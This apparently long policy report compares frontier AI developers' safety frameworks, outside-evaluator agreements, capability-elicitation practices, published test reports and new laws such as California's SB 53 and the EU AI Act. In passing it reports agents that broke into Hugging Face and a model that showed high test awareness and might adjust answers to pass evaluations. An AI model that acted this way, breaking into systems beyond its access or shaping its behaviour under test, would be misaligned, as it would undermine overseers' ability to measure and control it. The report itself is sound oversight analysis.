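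The accord includes several things that most frameworks lack. Its internal team would do much of what an internal audit department does, and its board committee would make someone outside management responsible for following up problems. xAI's 2025 framework, for example, has no comparable committee.

Outsiders could check the promise about the board committee fairly easily by asking who sits on it and whether any members are executives. The promise about an auditor is much weaker, because the four commitments give no deadline, set no minimum amount of access and don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. One evaluator examining one control for a week might be enough to meet it. A company that still had no auditor a year later could claim to be looking for one.

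According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are supposed to develop standards together. Unlike the state laws that require audits, the accord is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it adds no regulatory requirements.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI carried out their promises

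Negotiations with evaluators were difficult at first. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

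Ten days later, Anthropic announced a more generous agreement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

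The table compares the terms of four agreements. The details for Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The details for OpenAI come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for the Apollo agreement, from the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

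| Developer and evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR employees have access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | METR needs no approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
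| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people work at OpenAI for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo publishes two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
| OpenAI and Transluce | For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce can use a handful of models and review selected internal tests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

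Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to what Amodei promised. The terms "roughly equal" and "narrow" are open to interpretation, but METR can tell the public when it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic would then have to defend an unreasonable redaction publicly. SecureBio cannot yet object publicly in this way, though Anthropic will consider giving it more freedom after the current review.

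Transluce has a similar way of exposing restrictions. It can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot, so one of the concerns about Accenture's arrangement doesn't apply, but OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team.

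The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so the public has good reason to care about models that OpenAI hasn't released. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so it could act on a problem with an internal model, but outsiders wouldn't know whether it had.

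Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outside researchers find what they have missed.

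Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe the two may avoid evaluators even when the written terms allow them to talk.

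METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will analyse the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of its findings.

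OpenAI told its critics that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details aren't settled. Starting small is reasonable when neither the company nor the evaluators have done this before, but the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

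ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presents the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI left out Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. That pledge was specific enough for Transluce to show that its pilot didn't meet it. The accord requires so little of an outside auditor that almost any of these pilots could satisfy it.

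## Elicitation promises compared with published test reports

Whether a test shows that a model has reached a capability threshold depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. METR describes several ways to underestimate a model. The model may refuse a request that it would have answered if prompted differently. Testers may give it too little room to reason or no tools, such as web search or a way to run code. They may skip extra training that would have made it better at the task. A developer whose tests have any of these flaws could rate a dangerous model below a threshold without breaking its framework.

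### How test settings can decide the result

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Meta tested the model on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. With a generous limit on how much it could write, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 92.9% of single attempts. Meta calculated that the success rate would have been 35.4% at the tightest limit it plotted, roughly 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt.

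Meta runs harder tests, based on real attacks, only on models that score well enough on Cybench. If the pass mark were 50%, for instance, Muse Spark 1.1 would pass with the large limit and fail with the small one.

The small limit would also have made Muse Spark 1.1 look weaker than its predecessor, Muse Spark 1.0, which scored 42.5% under the small limit and 65.4% under a large one. The newer model reasons for longer before it reaches its first solutions, so a small limit lowers its score more. A developer that kept its old settings could conclude that its new models were less dangerous than the old ones.

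Repeated attempts matter too, since an attacker can usually try again. Given ten tries at each exercise, Muse Spark 1.0 solved 79.0% of the exercises at least once, and Muse Spark 1.1 solved 97.0%.

Muse Spark 1.1 did only slightly better on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, when Meta doubled the time allowed. It solved 5 of 869 tasks with two hours per task and 7 with four hours. This is better evidence of a real limit than one low score would be, though better tools or prompts might still have helped.

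### What the frameworks promise about elicitation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores how well each developer explains how its tests match what real attackers could do. OpenAI scores 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft score 75% each, and five developers score 0%. METR found no commitment on elicitation in the frameworks of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, all late adopters.

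The table summarises the clauses METR quoted from the other seven in December 2025. A dash means the clause doesn't cover the point. Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps.

| Developer and version | Refusals | Tools and prompts | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Test a version that almost never refuses | Highest settings and best available scaffolding | Depends on expected access, for example if OpenAI will release the weights |
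| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Test without safety mechanisms | Consider what a realistic attacker would have | At least basic training to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | – | "Appropriate" scaffolding | – |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | – | Optimised prompts, several models working together, useful tools | Training on the tested capability, as an alternative to better prompts and tools |
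| G42, first version, 2025 | Overcome them | Better prompts and tools | Yes, as one of its techniques |
| Meta, version 1.1, 2025 | – | Tools and scaffolding a particular attacker might use | – |
| Amazon, first version, 2025 | – | – | – |

Amazon's promise of "maximal capability evaluations" has the strongest wording in the table, but it doesn't name a method, so an outsider couldn't tell a maximal test from an ordinary one.

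The early publishers' elicitation commitments are not consistently better than the late adopters'. Among the late adopters, Microsoft matches Anthropic's score, and G42 names more elicitation techniques than Google DeepMind. But all five frameworks with no elicitation commitment are from late adopters, so that group has most of the poor results as well as some good ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic made different assumptions about theft. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic told testers to assume that someone might steal the weights, and a thief could retrain the model. OpenAI's clause uses a planned release of the weights as its example of when to do such retraining. OpenAI also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people will keep finding better ways to use it.

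None of the seven clauses sets a minimum number of attempts, a token limit or an amount of expert effort. A developer could promise, for example, "We will test a version that doesn't refuse, give it ten attempts at each task, and keep doubling its token limit until the score rises by less than two points." Anyone with the results could check whether the developer had kept that promise, and the developer wouldn't be tied to a test that might soon be obsolete.

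If a G42 model scores lower on public tests than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This rule saves a smaller company a lot of expensive testing, but it also makes weak elicitation especially tempting, because G42's model is more likely to be presumed below the threshold if G42 puts less effort into those first tests.

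### How often developers promise to test

Anthropic scored 100% for the timing of its tests and Naver 90%, while seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment if, since the last one, effective computing power had grown at least fourfold or six months' worth of improvements in training and elicitation had built up. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more computing. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if a system's performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft's 2025 framework promised a new evaluation at least every six months.

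If growth were steady, the calendar deadline would usually have arrived before the growth condition was met. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's illustration, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months and sixfold growth nearly ten. The growth conditions matter mainly when a new model is a sudden jump from the last one.

Testing on fixed dates also catches the added danger when outsiders build much better scaffolding for an unchanged model, which other triggers miss. OpenAI's framework applies to new frontier models, major internal agents and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Google DeepMind's 2025 text promised another assessment for a new version with meaningful new capabilities, and Amazon promises one before a major update. Microsoft's six-monthly evaluation was meant to catch progress such as better scaffolding.

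Naver's high score should be read with some caution. The company describes quarterly testing as its "goal", so missing a quarter wouldn't clearly break a promise. It also sets no capability thresholds and makes no commitment on elicitation, so a reader can't tell which results would concern it or how hard it will try to elicit a model's capabilities.

Anthropic and Microsoft have since replaced these versions of their frameworks. METR listed no update to Naver's.

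Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a new reasoning mode that is stronger than the existing version of the model. Meta ran only some of its usual evaluations on this mode, giving priority to those most relevant to the improvement in reasoning. This is reasonable because Meta had already examined the model, but stronger reasoning could also raise scores on the tests that Meta left out.

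### Four test reports from Amazon and Meta

Amazon and Meta have both published detailed reports of tests under their frameworks. The table compares two from each company.

| Model and report date | How hard the developer pushed | Outside participants | Result against the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier (Amazon), July 2025 | One response per hacking exercise, with content filters active in some tests | Nemesys Insights on weapons, METR on automated research | Below all three thresholds |
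| Nova 2.0 Lite (Amazon), January 2026 | Best of three reasoning settings on several tests, hacking both alone and with human help | The same two organisations, with nearly 800 participants in the weapons study | Below all three thresholds |
| Muse Spark (Meta), April 2026 | Optimised prompt, tools, and a version without safety training for some tests | Apollo Research and Irregular, among others | High risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards |
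| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta), July 2026 | Version without refusal training for weapons and hacking tests, up to ten attempts on Cybench | Biosecurity consultants and outside attackers testing the safeguards | As for Muse Spark, and Meta could not rule out high risk for cybersecurity |

Both companies compared their results with the thresholds in their frameworks, but the frameworks define those thresholds in words rather than as test scores. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a test of virology troubleshooting, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. Amazon still placed the model below its biological threshold. That may be correct, but no score on this test could have shown whether the model had crossed the threshold.

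### When practice falls short of the promise

The tests in Amazon's first report fall short of the "maximal capability" evaluation the company promised. Amazon's thresholds concern what a model *can* do, yet *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which safeguards interfered. In one hacking exercise, Nova Premier worked out how to attack a program, but a content filter blocked it before it could write the attack. The report attributes several other failures to the model's caution. If that explanation is right, these tests measured the model's tendency to refuse and the quality of its filters, neither of which would hinder someone who stole the weights.

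The biological tests had a similar problem. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, chose 120 questions whose answers might help someone make a weapon. Nova Premier refused 17% outright, partly avoided another 18% and answered the other 78 questions directly. Experts thought it should definitely have refused 44 of the questions it answered. They gave its direct answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this limited study that the model often showed an ability necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold.

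METR found the same weakness in simulations of risky research projects, where filters had been active, and advised Amazon to repeat some of the tests with them off. The filters probably didn't change the conclusion about automated research. METR had checked the model's work on six machine-learning tasks and found that every solution either failed or was much worse than the reference solution, with no sign that refusals were hiding greater ability. It thought better prompts or modest extra training were unlikely to make a difference, a judgement that doesn't extend to biology or hacking.

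xAI's Grok 4 is a simpler case. The company released the model in July 2025, at first without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI might have had a technical defence. Its draft framework of February 2025 covered only future models that it wasn't yet developing, and outsiders couldn't easily tell when work on Grok 4 had begun. But the company could have published whatever results it had, whether or not the draft applied.

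A month later, xAI adopted its numerical limits on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions and on dishonesty on the MASK benchmark. Exact limits are useful only if someone outside the company can see the results. Outsiders can run MASK, as Meta did on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the biology and chemistry test is internal, so readers depend on xAI to publish that score.

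Meta also published its full results late. It launched Muse Spark on 8 April and said the model had gone through extensive safety evaluation (Fortune, 2026), but the safety report is dated 28 April. For almost three weeks, users had only the company's summary.

A developer that has published no test report may still have kept its promises. Magic's policy requires a full set of dangerous-capability tests only after its models pass a certain score on programming problems. G42 does not require in-depth tests for a model covered by its presumption. In both cases, outsiders would need to see the scores from the first, simpler tests to know whether a report was due.

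### When practice goes further than the promise

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to take account of the tools an attacker might use, and version 2 says that it typically tests a model without its safety measures. The 2026 reports are much more specific. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a "helpful-only" version of the model that had no alignment training, so refusals were less likely to mask its abilities. Meta used a fixed prompt optimised to bring out the model's general abilities. For longer tasks, it adjusted the tools and scaffolding, including a way to compress earlier work so that the model didn't run out of context.

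Meta also stated what its testing left out. It didn't retrain Muse Spark to be as harmful as possible, because it assumed that an attacker wouldn't have the weights. That assumption fits an ordinary user but not someone who steals the weights, a possibility Anthropic told testers to consider in its 2025 policy. Meta also didn't fully assess whether the model could help a well-resourced group create a new biological weapon. It postponed that work until a later release made it necessary, although it believed that Muse Spark might pose similar risks in that area.

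Some of the July details suggest that Meta could have done more to elicit the model's abilities. In CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, Muse Spark 1.1 was allowed one submission per task and succeeded 59.0% of the time. It used debuggers and similar tools in well under 10% of its attempts. It succeeded 73% of the time when it used a debugger and 57% when it didn't. The model may have chosen the debugger for tasks that suited it, so the difference doesn't prove that the tool helped. Meta could easily have tested this by telling the model to use a debugger on every task.

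Amazon's second report went further than the first in some respects. Krishna and colleagues had promised more rigorous studies, and six months later *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent study with nearly 800 participants. The study found that Nova 2.0 Lite meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon added filters and more monitoring on the subject. By publishing this unwelcome result, Amazon did much more than an outsider could have demanded based on the framework's phrase about maximal evaluations.

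The report doesn't give the size of the improvement, though, or explain why a "meaningful" uplift did not count as the "material" uplift in Amazon's threshold. It also treats the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as confirmation that existing safety systems worked, which suggests that participants used the model with its safeguards on. If so, Amazon again learned more about its safeguards than about the model's full abilities.

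Amazon's hacking tests were more thorough. Testers used realistic networks from the training company Hack The Box. The model first worked alone, then got more context where it had failed, and finally worked with a person. Amazon reported only a small improvement, in cloud security. The framework could have described these three stages without specifying a particular test.

The early publishers still do better overall. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on the tests they carry out as well as on their frameworks. In July 2026, its panel graded risk assessment at C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and D- for xAI. The institute credited Anthropic with strong elicitation and OpenAI with broad tests and strong outside testing. It found no data from xAI on automated AI research. Its evidence predates the Muse Spark 1.1 report, and it didn't grade Amazon.

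The gap can disappear on individual tests. Meta noted in April that Anthropic's Cybench score for Claude Opus 4.6 covered 37 of the 40 exercises, while Meta's own score covered all 40. It also noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many attempts GPT-5.4 made at each scenario in CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks across several computers. Meta competes with both companies, so it had a reason to point this out, but readers need these details to compare scores.

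Meta evidently knows how many attempts and tokens and how much time its models get in testing, and it can publish those figures without helping attackers. It could therefore set minimums for them in its framework. Amazon could promise to run a study with human participants and to test a version of the model with its filters off. Neither company would need new science to make these commitments, whether or not the omissions are deliberate.

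### What a developer's own report can't show

A low score can result from a weak model or a weak test. The developer knows which other prompts its staff tried, which tests they dropped and how much time they spent, but readers see only what it publishes. Outside reviewers help if they can see more than the final scores. METR based its conclusion about Nova 2.0 Lite mainly on transcripts and test scores that Amazon supplied, along with information to help rule out severe under-elicitation.

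A developer can also make outside support sound broader than it was. Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agreed Nova 2.0 Lite was "safe for public release". In the same report, METR states only that the model had not crossed Amazon's threshold for automated AI research. Nemesys assessed weapons risks, and the report describes no outside review of the hacking results. METR had also given Amazon feedback while the company was writing its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which METR later helped to apply.

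Scores from different reports may not be comparable even when the model and test have the same names. Meta's April report gives Muse Spark 1.0 an average of 46.2 on BioDesign Tools, a set of computational biology tasks, but the July report gives it 39.2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 59.5 to 62.4, so stricter marking alone can't easily explain the changes, though different settings might.

Progress between models can also be hard to separate from changes in testing. Muse Spark 1.0 scored 65.4% on Cybench with its ordinary training, while Muse Spark 1.1 scored 92.9% in a version without refusal training. Meta removes refused attempts before scoring, so the difference in refusal training may account for little of the rise. An outsider would have to run both versions of both models to be sure.

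Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research told Meta that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed. In Meta's own tests, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. It acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a test look credible, and that observing the model's behaviour alone couldn't rule this out.

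Outside testers solve part of this problem when they publish their own results. Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models, did so in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found that the model could explore a network and sometimes break in, but could not complete a full attack in CyScenarioBench, which matches the score of zero in Meta's report. Readers can compare the two accounts of the hacking tests, but they mostly have to rely on Meta's account of the biological tests that led it to rate the model high risk.

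## What changed when frameworks were rewritten and when law required them

A developer that publishes a precise clause and later deletes it evidently knew how to write it, so lack of expertise can't explain its absence. The developer may have learned that the clause was wrong, or that keeping it took more effort than it was worth. It may also have changed only the document. As *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, a company can simplify its public text while making its internal process stricter.

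The developer's stated reasons and its competitors' frameworks help to distinguish these cases. If another company still follows a similar clause, the developer could probably have kept its own.

### Wording that xAI and Google DeepMind removed

xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks in 2025 while SaferAI was scoring them, which let its researchers compare the old and new wording. The table shows the main changes they found. A red team is a group of testers who play the part of attackers.

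| Developer and versions | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to have outside red teams test them | xAI "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Contacting law enforcement | A commitment to notify "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Automated AI research | Progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Progress speeds up substantially "from historical rates" |
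| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Updating a safety case | The company "will" update it through red-teaming and new threat models | The company "may" update it if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Who reviews decisions | Three councils, by name | "Appropriate governance function" |
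| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Rivals' models | No provision | A marginal-risk clause |

xAI's August text also dropped the capability thresholds in its draft and added the numerical limits on restricted answers and dishonesty. The company became more exact about scores it could measure by itself and less exact about anything that involved outsiders. Even the numbers came with a reservation, because xAI introduced them as thresholds it "may utilize", according to the wording that METR quotes.

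xAI had promised outside testing six months earlier and didn't explain the change, so readers can't tell whether it had decided against the testing or had tried and failed to arrange it, which might have been hard for a young company.

The clearest case at Google DeepMind is that its rewritten framework no longer names its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The old text joined the three with "and/or", so it did not specify which would review a given decision, but readers knew where to direct a question. Even if Google DeepMind had reorganised its committees, it could have named the new ones.

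Google DeepMind's change to the research threshold is easier to defend, because it is hard to measure how fast AI research would have gone without AI. Even a threshold as specific as "twice the rate of 2020–2024" depends on how the company measures progress. Anthropic had the same difficulty, but it kept its factor of two and rewrote the definition around it. This suggests that Google DeepMind could have done the same, although Anthropic needed several attempts.

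Google DeepMind may also have had security reasons for describing biological tasks less precisely. Version 2.0 mentioned "dual-use scientific protocols", meaning laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, while version 3.0 refers only to uplift in reference scenarios. But secrecy doesn't explain why the company stopped listing what it would monitor after a release, such as attempted misuse, further tests of the protected model, and statistics about its own monitoring.

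Some of the precision came back in version 3.1 in April 2026, but the names of the councils did not.

### What Anthropic learned from breaking exact promises

Only Anthropic has a long public record of what it changed and why. Version 1.0 of its policy (September 2023) contained several numbers that later versions lack. Anthropic would test its models every three months and use 1% of a model's computing power for elicitation. As a buffer, its tests had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale below the dangerous level.

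After a year, Anthropic checked its own record and reported where it had fallen short:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers.
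- It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible. Version 2.0 (October 2024) removed the 1% and the buffer and doubled the testing interval to six months.

Some of the company's reasons are stronger than others. Under the three-month interval, teams spent time on frequent testing that they could have spent improving the tests, so the longer interval may well have led to better testing. The buffer required predictions that nobody could make with confidence. But the missing elicitation techniques were ordinary work that the company had failed to do, and a stricter clause could have addressed that as well as a looser one.

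Outsiders know about the three-day delay only because the policy set a numerical time limit and Anthropic reported missing it. A company that had promised only to test "regularly" could have tested three days later without breaking its commitment.

Even when a developer explains a change, its timing can make the change hard to judge. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third security level had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger for biological weapons was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic lowered the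 standard shortly before having to meet it.

### The removal of Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment dated from the first version. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. GovAI adds that frameworks like this one became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

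Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed the unilateral promise. Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not arisen yet.

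The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay its own work only in certain situations:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
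- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic trained a model that could guide a science graduate through making a known weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers, neither promise to delay would apply. The company would instead rely on its plan to keep protections at least as strong as they are now.

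If the model could replace the researchers and a rival with weak safeguards was three months behind, Anthropic would have to decide whether three months was a significant lead. If it decided it wasn't, it could go ahead without breaking its promise. An outsider would need to know the state of the rival's unreleased models to dispute that decision.

The old promise also contained an exception, which the rewrite made the normal case. Under version 2.2, as quoted by SaferAI, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones and the extra risk from Anthropic's own model would be small. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

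Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it changed its mind about what a company should promise when its rivals have promised less. It was evidently able to make the promise, since it had done so for more than two years, and it hadn't found a factual mistake in the clause, as it had with the buffer. If Anthropic is right about its rivals, keeping the clause could have made things worse. But dropping it also makes the situation Anthropic fears more likely, because other developers now have one fewer competitor that is bound to stop.

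In return, the rewrite added some things that outsiders can check. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which cover the dangers of its models as a whole, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. It calls these goals public targets and "not hard commitments", but it grades itself on them. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its planned security research projects. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

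Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework (July 2026), the latest in METR's *Published company policies*, loosened one requirement and tightened another. Anthropic now has to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It must also disclose in general terms when it has redacted something from the public version. Anthropic explains both changes, so readers can dispute its reasoning, which they can't do with xAI's or Google DeepMind's changes.

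### OpenAI's practice moves ahead of its text

OpenAI's April 2025 revision made its framework better in some ways and worse in others. AI Lab Watch found that version 2 explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and gave much more attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the standard for safeguards was unclear.

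OpenAI's updated framework dropped the 2023 beta's promise of a dedicated workstream for finding new kinds of risk, along with its admission that its own list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". SaferAI now gives nine of the twelve developers 0% for looking for unknown risks and none of them more than 10%, so almost no other developer has written a similar commitment. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

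On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework again. Its agents had by then broken into Hugging Face, and it suspected that Astra was Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

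OpenAI changed its practice before it changed the text of its framework. It began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

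By 18 November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to public use. It held that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access.

"No live internet access" is more specific than almost anything in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI put it in a blog post, which describes the company's current practice and doesn't oblige it to announce changes. OpenAI already follows these rules, so it could write them into its framework. If the new version leaves them out, it will most likely be because OpenAI wanted to remain free to change them.

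### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law defines this as a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA easily pass the revenue test, so whether the law covers them depends on how much computing they have used to train a model. Magic's revenue is too low for the law to cover it, however capable its models are.

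The law is stricter about whether developers follow their frameworks than about what the frameworks contain. According to the text quoted by METR, a developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A threshold of "meaningful uplift" would probably satisfy this requirement. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The unexplained revisions of 2025 would be harder to repeat under that rule, though the law doesn't require a good justification.

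A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. For a company large enough to fall under the law, one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A public finding that the company had broken its safety promises could hurt it more than the fine. SaferAI notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

The EU covers more companies than California and asks for more precise text. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses them. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance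 another way.

Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and the tiers must be "measurable". Each risk must have at least one tier that the developer's model has not reached, so that there is always a threshold left to trigger further action.

This rule may soon affect OpenAI. Astra has already reached Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the Preparedness Framework's two levels. If OpenAI's document for the EU uses the same two levels, the company will need to describe a third for hacking ability beyond Critical.

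The EU's rule about publication is weaker than California's. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whose officials can ask about vague passages, but journalists and researchers can't necessarily read the frameworks. A developer could give the office exact test scores and leave them out of the public version.

Other states are following. New York's RAISE Act, which also applies to large developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 is the only law discussed here that requires independent audits, starting in 2028. Auditors can judge whether a company followed its framework only if the clauses are specific enough to violate, so audits may expose vague wording more effectively than fines do.

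### Voluntary and legal texts compared

Microsoft, Meta and xAI all replaced their frameworks in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. METR's list showed no update from Amazon or NVIDIA by the end of 2025. Meta's two versions allow a fairly close comparison between a late adopter's voluntary framework and the one it wrote when the law was in force.

| Point | Version 1.1, 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
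| Capability thresholds for weapons | Critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Levels defined by how much the model helps |
| Elicitation | Consider the tools an attacker might use | Typically test a version without safety measures, with no fixed list of tests |
| Safeguards and stopping | Stop developing a critical model if Meta can't mitigate the risk, and limit access to a few experts | Security measures for each risk level before Meta considers deployment, and more safeguards if an officer demands them |
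| Decision authority | Company leaders from several disciplines take part | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides |

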